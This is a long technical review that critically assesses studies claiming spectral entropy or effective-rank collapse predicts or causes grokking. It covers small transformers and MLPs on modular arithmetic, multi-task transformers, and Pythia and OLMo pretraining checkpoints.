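Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 1,881 sums, or 20% of the addition table modulo 97, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. They computed the normalised entropy at regular intervals on their probe set of 512 training sums.

The networks fitted their training data within about 500 steps, and test accuracy then stayed near chance for thousands of steps. The first evaluation with at least 99% test accuracy, which the paper uses to date grokking, came at step 14,360 on average. By then, entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609, so the effective rank had fallen from about 44 directions to 19.

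The paper splits training into memorisation, entropy collapse and refinement after grokking. It sets the boundaries between these phases by accuracy, not entropy. The collapse phase starts when training accuracy reaches 95% and ends at grokking, so it contains 86% of the recorded points. Most of what the paper calls collapse is therefore a long, gradual decline in entropy, with a steeper drop near the end.

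Truong and colleagues date the steeper fall in entropy from the first evaluation at which entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five evaluations. This point came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. They note that ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

The entropy signal came 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy, but it may not have come before test accuracy first visibly improved. In the similar transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, test accuracy was already well above chance more than 1,000 steps before it reached 95%. If accuracy climbed as gradually here, it was already visibly rising when the entropy signal came.

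### The threshold

Truong and colleagues also describe the lead as the gap between entropy falling below a critical threshold of 0.609 and grokking. That threshold is the average entropy at the grokking step, and the run with the highest entropy grokked at 0.654. That run could have crossed the threshold before grokking only if its entropy had dipped and recovered, but the paper describes a steady decline. These figures conflict with the claim that every run crossed the threshold before grokking. In a second set of five runs, three grokked with their entropy still above 0.609.

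The spread between runs is also large compared with the lead time. The range from 0.584 to 0.654 is about 40% of the fall from 0.78 to 0.609. At the average rate of that fall, entropy takes almost 6,000 steps to cross the range.

Entropy kept falling after grokking in all ten runs, by a further 0.039 on average. It fell by an average of 0.000036 per step, about three times the average rate before grokking. These two figures imply that the recordings stopped only about 1,100 steps after grokking, while entropy was still falling fast. Truong, who also led the entropy study, later found that effective rank at grokking was above its final value in both activations and weights.

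Because entropy falls throughout training, it will eventually cross any level somewhat below its starting value. Any quantity that drifts steadily in one direction will also be near its average grokking value at around the time of grokking. The step count, for example, has a "threshold" of 14,360. Showing that 0.609 matters would require finding that entropy stays above it in transformers that memorise but never grok, and all ten of these transformers grokked.

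### Other tasks

Five runs each on multiplication and subtraction modulo 97 gave thresholds close to the one for addition. The paper lists the same average grokking step (21,560) and threshold (0.589) for both tasks. Separate experiments would be unlikely to match on both values, so one row may be a copying error.

Truong and colleagues also trained the transformer to combine permutations of five objects, a task known as S5. There are 120 permutations, and the order in which two are applied usually matters, unlike in addition. All ten runs grokked, on average at step 4,380 and an entropy of 0.655. A monitor set to 0.609 would have given a warning too late, so a researcher would need several complete runs on each new task to calibrate the monitor.

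The rule that detected collapse before grokking in every addition run did so in only five of the ten S5 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the five misses to the short training time, which they say limited the 1,000-step detection window. But a 4,000-step run contains many overlapping windows of that length. A simpler explanation is that entropy in those five networks did not fall steeply enough before grokking for the rule to detect it.

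The paper links the higher threshold to the larger number of possible answers, 120 instead of 97. The S5 runs also used a smaller share of the data and a different kind of operation, so the comparison can't show which difference raised the threshold.

### The forecast

To predict when a network will grok, Truong and colleagues fitted a power law to the evaluations before grokking, pooled across the ten runs:

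steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 13,200 steps remaining at an entropy of 0.78, 5,500 at 0.709 and 1,700 at 0.659. It explains 54% of the variance in the time remaining. Its typical error is about 3,000 steps, so the 95% interval for a single run is roughly ±6,000 steps.

The paper compares the entropy gap with six other predictors. The gap explained 51% of the variance, entropy without the threshold 38%, and the total size of the weights 7%. Predictors based on training accuracy or on rates of change did worse than always guessing the average. The comparison omits the natural baseline, which is the number of steps already trained. The paper's confidence interval for the average grokking time implies that individual runs varied by about 4,000 steps. Subtracting the elapsed steps from that average would therefore give a typical error of about 4,000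 steps, compared with 3,000 for the formula. Entropy seems to add some information beyond the step count, but not much.

The paper's main reported accuracy is much better, with an average error of 4.1%, or 3.2% when the formula is fitted on nine runs and tested on the tenth. These errors are measured one step before grokking, as a percentage of the whole time to grok, so 4.1% is about 590 steps. At that point, a rule that always predicted grokking at the next step would have been almost exactly right.

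For the second set of runs, the last column gives the pooled formula's result for each network's entropy when it grokked.

| Run | Grokking step | Entropy at grokking | Steps still remaining, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,300 | 0.607 | None, already below 0.609 |
| 2 | 11,300 | 0.617 | 85 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 0.555 | None, already below 0.609 |
| 4 | 9,200 | 0.654 | 1,470 |
| 5 | 26,500 | 0.621 | 170 |

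The formula still predicted a wait of 1,470 steps after run 4 had generalised. Run 3 must have passed 0.609 well before it generalised, and the formula gives no prediction below that level.

The paper also claims an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking step. A researcher can't identify that forecast during training, because its error is known only after the network groks. Early forecasts can also be accurate without using anything specific to the run. If every run starts at an entropy of about 0.78, the formula initially predicts grokking at about step 13,200 each time. That is within 20% for any run that groks between steps 11,000 and 16,500, as runs 1 to 3 did. For run 5, which took 26,500 steps, the same forecast would have been off by about 50%.

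Truong and colleagues sensibly recommend treating the forecasts as rough probabilities. They also suggest stopping a run as soon as entropy crosses the threshold, to save the last 7% of training without losing accuracy. This would not work, because by their own account the network has not yet generalised at that point.

### Entropy and Fourier structure

Nanda and colleagues had shown that a network can do modular addition with angles. To check whether falling entropy reflects that solution, Truong and colleagues measured Fourier alignment alongside entropy in the second set of five runs.

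They took the ten directions with the largest variance and computed each probe sum's position along each of them. They then compared these positions with 96 reference waves, the cosine and sine of the correct answer at each of 48 frequencies. Each direction's score is its strongest correlation with any wave, and the alignment is the average of the ten scores. An alignment of 1 would mean that each of the ten directions follows a single wave.

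Alignment was 0.115 at the start of training, rose to about 0.25 during roughly the first 200 steps, and reached about 0.62 at grokking. The starting value is what chance would produce, since with 512 probe sums the best of 96 correlations with pure noise averages about 0.12. Alignment, which unlike entropy uses knowledge of the task, changed earlier. It roughly doubled during memorisation, while entropy was still high.

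Before grokking, the correlation between entropy and alignment within a run averaged −0.82. Truong and colleagues take this as evidence that both measures summarise the same structural change, and they report a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁸. The p-value is not meaningful because its calculation treats successive evaluations of the same network as independent. Any two quantities that trend in opposite directions through training will have a strong negative correlation, whatever causes the trends.

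Comparing runs at the same stage avoids the shared trend. At the grokking step, the correlation between entropy and alignment across the five runs is −0.48. This is the expected direction, but five runs are too few to show much. The link is plausible, since a network that relies on a few waves should put most of its variance into a few directions. The evidence would be more convincing if the changes in the two measures from one evaluation to the next were also correlated.

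### Other early signals on the same tasks

Other measures of representations give a similar amount of advance warning. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tracked how well a near-identical transformer's representations separate the possible answers. On held-out inputs, Golwala divided the average squared distance between the centres of answer classes by the average squared spread within a class, and flagged the point when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

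Across eight seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The networks took an average of 5,100 steps to grok, so the lead was about 19% of the time to grok, compared with 7% for the entropy signal. The runs used 30% of the table instead of 20%, which probably explains much of the difference in grokking time. In all eight runs, the total size of the weights gave a signal only after grokking.

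The ratio requires the correct answers for held-out inputs. Anyone who has those can also track test loss, so test loss is a fairer baseline than accuracy. Spectral entropy's main practical advantage is that it requires no answers. On S5, Golwala reports a much longer lead of 14,800 steps from a single run. But in that run the weight-size signal also led by 12,600 steps, after lagging in every arithmetic run. The long lead may therefore have more to do with thresholds tuned on another task than with the approach of generalisation.

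The direction of change can also depend on the measure. Truong cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations rose briefly as generalisation began and then fell to a lower level. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the surface the representations occupy, even if that surface is curved, so it could rise while spectral entropy falls.

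### Collapse without generalisation

The most important test of whether falling entropy predicts generalisation is whether entropy also falls in a network that doesn't generalise. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer on the same task with modulus 41, and both memorised the training data within 500 steps. The transformer grokked at about step 1,600. The MLP's entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Its Fourier alignment never rose above 0.052, which is no better than chance.

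They conclude that entropy collapse is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, and suggest that the MLP's architecture doesn't favour the right kind of features. They cite Liu and colleagues for the claim that MLPs don't grok modular arithmetic at any modulus. However, MLPs did grok it in experiments by Mehendale and Chopra and in later work by Truong, so architecture alone can't explain the failure.

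An entropy of 0.15 is also so low that it may reflect a different kind of change. In a layer of 128 neurons, one direction holding 91% of the variance would produce it, even if the other 127 directions shared the rest evenly. The transformer's entropy of about 0.6 can occur without such a dominant direction. Plotting the share of variance in the largest direction would show whether the two networks went through the same process to different degrees.

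The paper also contradicts itself about the MLP. An appendix recommends stopping a run if its entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for 30,000 steps, and claims that this rule identified every MLP that failed to grok. But the rule would not flag an MLP whose entropy falls to 0.15.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP needed more time. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) trained MLPs on addition modulo 97 for up to 500,000 steps, and four of the five runs grokked. Kazanskii measured the participation ratio of the last hidden layer and dated collapse to the first step at which the ratio fell below half its initial value.

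| Kazanskii's four MLP runs that grokked | Average step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio falls below half | 19,100 | 2,000 |
| Grokking | 283,400 | 33,500 |
| Gap between the two | 264,300 | 33,800 |

If Kazanskii had stopped these runs at step 80,000, they would have looked like the MLP of Truong and colleagues, with collapsed representations and no generalisation. The two experiments used different moduli and networks, so that MLP might never have grokked even with more training. Either way, the collapse would have been of little use as a warning. Collapse did precede grokking in all of Kazanskii's runs, as reported, but it came in the first 7% of the wait and had very little to do with when grokking occurred.

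The collapse may instead mark the fading of the initial weights. Kazanskii used a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, which give a pruning time of 10,000 steps. The collapse came after about two pruning times, at nearly the same step in each run, while grokking came after about 28, at a step that varied much more. When Kazanskii raised the weight decay to 1, which shortens the pruning time to 1,000 steps, grokking came at step 27,200 on average, or about 27 pruning times. The match is partly luck, since the standard deviation in that group was 43,900 steps, but it suggests that weight decay strongly affects when grokking happens.

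Kazanskii is inconsistent about when the collapse happens. The training curves are described as showing dimensionality that stayed high for most of training and collapsed sharply near the grokking transition. In the timing analysis, the same kind of network had lost half its dimensionality more than 260,000 steps before that transition. Both could be true if dimensionality fell in two stages, first by more than half and then further at grokking. In that case, only the second fall would be close to the change in behaviour, and it would come too late to give much warning.

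The paper's tables also imply different average grokking times for MLPs of the same width trained on the same task with the same five seeds. Among successful runs, the average is 283,000 steps in one table, about 291,000 in another and about 328,000 in a third. The gap between collapse and grokking is so large that these differences don't affect the conclusion. A more serious limit is that Kazanskii reports the timing of collapse only for this one task and architecture. Narrower MLPs, with 32 or 64 hidden units, never grokked in 500,000 steps. Checking whether their representations also collapsed would have directly tested for false alarms.

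A low entropy or participation ratio preceded generalisation by about 1,000 steps in one set of networks and by more than 250,000 steps in another. A third network also reached a low value but did not generalise within 80,000 steps.

### Eight tasks at six sizes

These experiments all use one small task at a time and a fixed training set. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers on eight tasks at once, with new examples generated throughout. The tasks were copying, reversing, comparing numbers, deciding whether a bit string has an odd or even number of ones, sorting, addition, remainders after division, and multiplication. Each had three difficulty levels, and the six models ranged from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Billa's experiments test whether representations change before a new ability appears, but this isn't grokking,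 because the networks don't memorise a fixed training set and generalise later.

Billa computed RankMe from the singular-value shares of the last layer's representations of 200 examples from each task. Billa counted a task as acquired once the model's accuracy stayed at 50% or higher for three checkpoints in a row. In every model and on every task, RankMe fell sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 and then recovered. For the tasks that Billa classes as hard (addition, remainders and multiplication), RankMe reached its low point before the model acquired the task. At medium difficulty, this held for every model size.

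The timing of the collapse is a poor guide to when a model will learn a task. The smallest model learned medium-difficulty remainders at step 6,500 and the largest at step 3,500, although their collapses came at about the same time. The four middle-sized models took 43,000 to 56,000 steps to learn to multiply two two-digit numbers, and the smallest model never learned to. The early collapse, which all the tasks shared, therefore preceded learning by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50,000 steps. Billa acknowledges that RankMe does not predict the order in which a model learns the hard tasks, but claims that it shows whether a model will acquire an ability. The smallest model's failure on multiplication is a counterexample.

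The perfect record for hard tasks also follows partly from the definition. Billa labels tasks easy or hard by when the models typically learn them, and hard tasks are those learned after the early reorganisation, so an event in the first 1,000 steps will almost always come before them. The learning rate also rises gradually over exactly those 1,000 steps at every model size, which might explain why the collapse happens at the same time in all of them.

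When easier and harder levels are included, the low point of RankMe no longer always came before acquisition. The table gives the share of hard tasks for which it did. The top four rows date acquisition by how far the log-probability of the right answer had moved from its initial to its final value, and the last row uses accuracy.

| Acquisition dated by | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25M | 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
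| 25% of the gain in log-probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of the gain | 100% | 89% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 75% of the gain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| 90% of the gain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 89% |

In the three larger models, the probability of the right answer had usually made half of its gain before RankMe reached its minimum. Billa prefers to measure accuracy because models at the halfway point still answer at most 15% of questions correctly, which is a fair reason when the question is whether a model can do a task. But the earlier rise in probability means that the representations changed before the improvement showed up in complete, correct answers, not before behaviour had begun to improve.

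To test whether the collapsed representations already contained the answers, Billa trained a linear classifier on them at each checkpoint. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the classifier predicted the next token of a remainder correctly about 80% of the time, while the models gave the full correct answer slightly less than half the time. Part of this gap arises because the classifier was scored on single tokens and the models on full answers. If its errors were independent, a classifier that gets 81% of single tokens right would get all five tokens of a copied string right only about 35% of the time. The smallest model had zero accuracy on the copying task just before acquiring it, so the classifier probably found information that the model could not yet use.

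### Deeper layers collapse further

Later layers collapsed further than earlier ones in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. For remainders in the model with 25 million parameters, RankMe at the low point was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the output layers down towards the input, but these values do not show which layer collapsed first. A test that froze one layer at a time early in training gave inconsistent results across seeds.

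For remainders, the RankMe of the last layer fell to about 2 at every model size. Billa suggests that the task needs at least two dimensions because the possible answers can be arranged around a circle. However, the low point came thousands of steps before most of the models could compute medium-difficulty remainders, so it is unlikely to reflect a learned solution. A large shared mean could also produce a low value, because RankMe doesn't subtract the mean.

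### A test on larger models

Billa then computed RankMe on three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. On seven sets of test questions, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% within the first few hundred steps and then partly recovered. None of the seven sets showed a lead, which Billa attributes to the questions being easy for models of this size.

Billa used a harder test, logical deduction puzzles that require putting several items in order. The largest model scored zero until at least step 10,000, then 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its RankMe on these puzzles was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, which matches the number of steps between the recovery and the 24% score. By the 50% rule that Billa used for the smaller models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps, almost all of training.

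The 410-million-parameter model went through the same collapse, reaching a similar low of 6.8, compared with 7.8 in the other model. It reached 28% on the puzzles at step 100,000 and then fell back to 4%. Because the event at step 32 occurred in both models, it did not distinguish the one that later learned the task from the one that didn't.

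## Experiments that change the spectrum on purpose

When spectral entropy falls before test accuracy rises, the fall may cause generalisation, may be a by-product of a general mechanism that forms first, or may share a cause with generalisation, such as weight decay. All three explanations can produce the same curves, so measuring the timing more carefully can't distinguish them.

Mehendale and Chopra applied Granger tests to their MLPs to check whether past changes in one series help predict the next changes in another. Changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in all 15 runs, and the reverse was true in at most six. They acknowledge that the tests capture only temporal order, and they base their causal conclusions on interventions.

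An intervention on the spectrum also changes other things in the network, so a convincing experiment needs a control that has the same side effects but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

### Mixing representations

Truong and colleagues tried to stop entropy from falling in their small transformers. At every training step, they mixed 90% of each representation with 10% of the next one in the batch and kept the answer to the original sum as the correct one. The training loss was the average of the losses on the original and mixed representations.

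| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step | p-value against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 0.044 |
| Mixing, weight norm matched to baseline | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 0.00005 |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.09. The third row is much stronger statistical evidence. Its average excludes the two runs that had not grokked by step 50,000, and counting them as 50,000 would raise the average to about 24,500.

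Mixing might delay grokking only because it changes the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. To test this, Truong and colleagues used a third condition in which they rescaled the weights to match the baseline's norm throughout training. Grokking was still delayed, so mixing can delay it without changing the norm. They conclude that entropy collapse is the primary driver of grokking, but ruling out one other explanation doesn't establish this one. Matching the norm also lengthened the delay by more than 3,000 steps. The rescaling may have had an effect of its own, which they couldn't measure because no condition used rescaling without mixing.

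A bigger difficulty is that mixing barely changes the spectrum directly. If the two representations come from unrelated sums, the mixed representations have 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original variance in every direction. Each direction keeps its share of the total variance, so the entropy stays the same. Any effect on entropy has to come from how the network responds to the altered loss.

The altered loss could delay grokking without involving entropy. Because the output layer is linear, the mixed scores are 90% the right sum's scores and 10% another sum's. Suppose each sum's right answer leads every other answer by 10 units. After mixing, the first sum's answer leads the other sum's answer by 8 units and the rest by 9, and the cross-entropy is nearly three times as large. A network that has memorised its training data therefore keeps getting larger gradients, which counteract weight decay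 and maintain what it memorised. That alone might prolong memorisation.

The paper is also unclear about whether mixing prevented the collapse or postponed it. According to its description of the entropy curves, mixing keeps entropy from falling below the threshold of 0.609. But all ten networks trained with mixing grokked, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the collapse is necessary for generalisation. If mixing only postponed the collapse, the experiment shows that mixing delayed both the collapse and grokking, as would happen if the two shared a cause.

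Truong and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their results. They call the evidence "interventional" and decline to claim full causation. They list altered gradients, changes in the optimiser's running estimates and effects on attention as possible confounders they did not eliminate. They also say they could not design a clean experiment to separate entropy from Fourier alignment. One of the paper's formal propositions still calls entropy collapse the "primary causal driver of generalisation", but the discussion is more reliable.

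### Penalising variance in the minor directions

Kazanskii did the opposite and forced the collapse to happen early. The method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization (GeomDR), adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + … + μ_d)

Here μ₁ to μ_d are the eigenvalues of a hidden layer's activation covariance, from largest to smallest, k is the target number of dimensions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 and k = 2, the penalty is 2λ. Minimising it pulls each representation towards the average along the minor directions and leaves the k leading directions alone. Kazanskii hypothesises that memorising solutions spread information over many weak directions and so incur a large penalty.

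The MLPs trained normally for 2,000 steps, long enough to start fitting the training data. The penalty then rose to full strength over 333 steps. On addition modulo 97, the average grokking step fell from 362,100 to 6,900, a factor of about 52. The baseline average counts one run that never grokked as 500,000 steps. The narrower MLPs that never grokked without the penalty all grokked with it, after about 20,000 steps on average.

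#### Strength, target and start time

Very weak penalties had little effect, and very strong ones destabilised training or prevented grokking. The best strength was 1 for addition, 3.3 for division and 33 for combining permutations. The permutation networks took about 176,000 steps on average at a strength of 1, compared with 12,800 at 33.

The target dimension mattered less than I would expect if the number of dimensions controlled generalisation. In layers of 128 neurons, targets of 16, 32 and 64 averaged 7,000 to 8,000 steps on addition. Targets of 2, 4 and 8 averaged 15,200 to 17,600, with a very wide spread between runs, so severe compression slowed some networks down. But a target of 48 also averaged 14,500, which suggests that a few slow runs account for much of the difference. Kazanskii reports that the participation ratio dropped sharply when the penalty switched on, then partly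 recovered to a level that depended on the target. Test accuracy was broadly similar at all of these levels.

The next table gives the average grokking step for different start times, with ten runs each. All the addition runs grokked, but one division run failed to grok at each of three start times. Kazanskii counts a failure as 500,000 steps, so the last column leaves out the failed runs.

| Penalty starts at step | Addition | Division | Division, failed runs removed |
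|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21,900 | 15,300 | 15,300 |
| 1,000 | 12,700 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | 61,900 | 13,200 |
| 4,000 | 8,100 | 66,400 | 18,200 |
| 8,000 | 21,400 | 62,800 | 14,200 |
| 16,000 | 25,500 | 24,500 | 24,500 |

Kazanskii sees a U shape in the addition results and infers a critical window, after useful structure has begun to form and before memorisation has become fixed. Some of the rise at late start times is automatic, because the penalty has no effect until it starts. The slow results from early starts are more interesting, but they don't appear in division, where networks penalised from step 500 did about as well as those penalised from step 2,000.

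#### Transformers and weight decay

The gains in transformers were much smaller. The best settings cut the average grokking step by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Those settings failed when Kazanskii widened the network but kept the target at four dimensions.

| Transformer width | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 of 5 grokked | 0 of 5 grokked |
| 32 | 5 of 5, step 65,400 | 5 of 5, step 34,100 |
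| 64 | 5 of 5, step 43,700 | 2 of 5 |
| 128 | 5 of 5, step 58,600 | 1 of 5 |

At the two larger widths, a penalty designed to make generalisation happen earlier mostly prevented it within 200,000 steps. Kazanskii suggests that the target needs retuning for each width. That is plausible, but it makes GeomDR a less useful test of the theory, because almost any result could then be attributed to a badly chosen target.

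The 52-fold speed-up also depends on a slow baseline, which used a weight decay of 0.1. Without GeomDR, a weight decay of 1 cut the average to 27,200 steps. The wide spread among those five runs is consistent with four networks grokking near step 8,000 and one taking more than 100,000. If so, strong weight decay usually works about as fast as GeomDR but is less reliable. The tuning was uneven too. Kazanskii tried five values of weight decay and the largest worked best, so an even larger one might have done better.

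The timing of the collapse is also a reason to doubt that it explains the speed-up. With a target of 64, GeomDR halved the participation ratio by step 3,700, about 15,000 steps earlier than in the baseline runs, but grokking happened about 277,000 steps earlier. The penalty must therefore do something besides halving the dimensionality sooner.

The penalty may produce the acceleration simply by making activations smaller. It uses the variances, not their shares of the total, so halving every activation cuts it by three quarters without changing the entropy or the participation ratio. The MLP's layers end in layer normalisation, which limits this effect, though any learned rescaling factors could still shrink the outputs. A control that penalised total variance, or the variance in the leading directions, would separate the effect of smaller activations from that of a change in the spectrum's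 shape, but Kazanskii doesn't include one. The method doesn't need an accurate spectrum, since estimating the covariance from 141 examples, barely more than the 128 dimensions, gave almost the same acceleration.

### Penalising the entropy of the weights

DeMoss and colleagues acted on the weights. According to Truong and colleagues, they built a regulariser from the spectral entropy of each layer's weight matrix,

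H(W) = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value, and showed that it induces grokking. DeMoss and colleagues were interested in how far a network can be compressed, and reported compression by a factor of 30 to 40.

The slope of H with respect to the i-th singular value is −(log sᵢ + H) / S, where S is the sum of the singular values and sᵢ is the i-th value's share of that sum. The slope is positive when sᵢ is smaller than exp(−H), which is 1 divided by the effective rank. Penalizing entropy therefore shrinks every singular value whose share is below that level and enlarges every one above it. In a matrix with an effective rank of 100, directions with less than 1% of the total shrink and those with more grow.

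Unlike weight decay, the penalty directly encourages only a change in the spectrum's shape, not smaller weights. If it induces grokking, smaller weights are probably not the whole explanation.

Second-hand accounts differ on the measure used by DeMoss and colleagues. Truong describes it as using squared singular values, while the formula above uses the singular values themselves. Both versions shrink directions whose share is below 1 divided by the effective rank. But as a singular value approaches zero, the push gets stronger with unsquared shares and fades with squared ones, so the weakest directions tend to survive in the squared version. A result from one version may therefore not carry over to the other.

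### Capping the rank of the weights

Mehendale and Chopra tested the most direct prediction of the causal account, that a network forced to have low rank from the start should grok sooner. They replaced a weight matrix W with the product AB of two thinner matrices, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W is at most r.

Writing a weight matrix W as a product of factors A and B changes how it trains even when the rank is unrestricted. The combined updates to A and B can speed up training, and weight decay on A and B acts as a penalty on the sum of W's singular values. So Mehendale and Chopra compared each rank cap with a factorised control whose inner dimension r was large enough not to limit the rank.

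In the MLP, factorising the first matrix without restricting its rank moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667. The onset came at step 2,450 with a rank cap of 64 and at step 4,133 with a cap of 32. Networks with a cap of 16 or below did not grok in 100,000 steps. The cap of 32 therefore appears to speed up grokking threefold when compared with the ordinary MLP, but delays it by about 2,500 steps when compared with the factorised control.

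The MLP's solution uses most of its directions, so caps should hurt it. The transformer is a fairer test because its finished solution needs only about 13 directions of the matrix that feeds the MLP block and about 8 of the embedding.

| Capped matrix | Maximum rank | Runs that grokked | Average onset, runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, not factorised | | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Input to the MLP block | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
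| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | |

No rank cap on the MLP block's input reliably made grokking start earlier. At rank 8, one run grokked early and the other four did not grok. Capping the embedding's rank stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, including runs where the cap was two to four times the rank that the finished solution uses. An embedding cap of 32 did worse than a cap of 24, and five runs per setting are too few to explain why.

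A softer intervention led to the same conclusion. Mehendale and Chopra penalised the sum of the singular values of the MLP's first matrix from step 0. This penalty shrinks every singular value by the same amount, so the smallest reach zero first. By step 11,500 the effective rank was 78.5, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. The penalty delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200, and penalties three or more times as strong prevented learning altogether.

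These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that low-rank weights cause grokking, at least when researchers impose low rank from the start of training. Compression after memorisation, which is when Kazanskii's penalty starts, could still help. A network may need extra directions to reach the general solution even if the final solution doesn't use them. The experiments also leave activation entropy mostly untested, because a layer's activations can concentrate in a few directions while its weights stay high-rank.

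### Weight decay and a shared cause

If weight decay drives both compression and generalisation, changing it should affect both. If weight decay affects generalisation through compression, settings that generalise sooner should also compress more.

Mehendale and Chopra found neither pattern in MLPs trained with squared error. Raising the decay from 0 to 0.1 made the later fall in effective rank about thirty times smaller, but delayed the onset of grokking only from step 12,700 to step 13,400.

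In MLPs trained with cross-entropy, weight decay affected the onset, but the final effective rank moved in the opposite direction from what a causal account would predict.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average onset | Effective rank of first matrix at the end, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 10,100 | 71.1 |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 4,500 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 2,300 | 115.7 |
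| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 of 5 | | 1.0 |

Among the networks that grokked, those that generalised first kept the most directions. At the two strongest settings, the weights shrank almost to zero, spectral entropy reached its lowest possible value (an effective rank of 1), and test accuracy stayed at chance.

After generalisation, the optimiser settings that Mehendale and Chopra varied left the effective rank anywhere from about 95 to 118 without affecting test accuracy.

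In Truong's networks with a fixed total weight size, those with larger sizes grokked later, with rank correlations of 0.85 on addition and 0.90 on multiplication. Size was only weakly related to when the embedding's effective rank settled, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.18. The group whose effective rank stayed near 42 still reached about 99% test accuracy, so a network can generalize almost fully without a compressed embedding.

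The results for transformers fit the idea that grokking and compression share a cause better than the results for MLPs do. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked and compressed strongly only with a weight decay of 1, not with 0.1 or 0.3. These runs don't show whether compression helped the models generalise.

Kazanskii's results are the main evidence against treating compression as a by-product, because changing a by-product directly should have no effect. However, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 brought no further gain once GeomDR was in use, as one would expect if both remove the same memorised structure. In that case, removing memorisation produces the gain, and the falling dimensionality is one effect of that removal. A much better test would compare a penalty that lowers the entropy of the activations without shrinking them against equally strong weight decay and a matched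 penalty on the leading directions.

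## Checkpoints of language models in pretraining

Most evidence about pretraining comes from checkpoints that developers have released. Researchers can retrain a one-layer transformer dozens of times with its spectrum altered, but doing the same with a language model of several billion parameters costs too much. In the main study of released checkpoints, Li and colleagues found that effective rank falls, rises and falls again while the loss declines almost steadily.

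Researchers measured five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, some smaller Pythia models, and the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which were trained on about four trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They recorded the last layer's representation of the final token, from which the model directly computes its scores for the next token. They then calculated RankMe and αReQ, which generally move in opposite directions.

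### Collapse, expansion and compression

The table uses Li and colleagues' names for the three phases. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions without answer choices, unlike SciQ, which is multiple choice.

| Phase | RankMe | What happens at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmup" | Falls quickly | The learning rate ramps up |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | Agreement with short-range word statistics climbs to its peak, and SciQ accuracy rises |
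| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again | TriviaQA accuracy rises abruptly, and SciQ accuracy keeps rising |

The first phase is short. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B had been trained on about 5 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of its training run. Li and colleagues gave it seven short prompts to continue, and it repeated itself, describing a sky that was "dark, dark, dark" until the text ended. By step 920,000 it wrote coherent scenes from the same prompts, though some were still repetitive.

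A collapsed spectrum could produce such loops. Token scores are a linear function of the last representation, so if the representations of all contexts lie near a few directions, the scores can differ between contexts in only a few ways. But a model that has learned little beyond which words are common would also repeat itself, whatever its spectrum.

The collapse coincides with the ramp-up of the learning rate, which developers raise gradually at the start to keep training stable. The same was true in Billa's eight-task transformers. Li and colleagues worked with finished runs, so they couldn't test whether a longer ramp would prolong the collapse. Billa also found an early fall and partial recovery in three Pythia models, using different probe inputs and singular-value shares, so the collapse does not depend on one probe set or formula.

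### Agreement with word counts

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Before neural networks, language models predicted the next token by counting what had followed the last few tokens in a body of text. Li and colleagues compared Pythia with an ∞-gram model, which extends this method with no fixed limit on context length. The model searches the training corpus for the whole context, dropping the first token and searching again until it finds a match, and then predicts from what followed.

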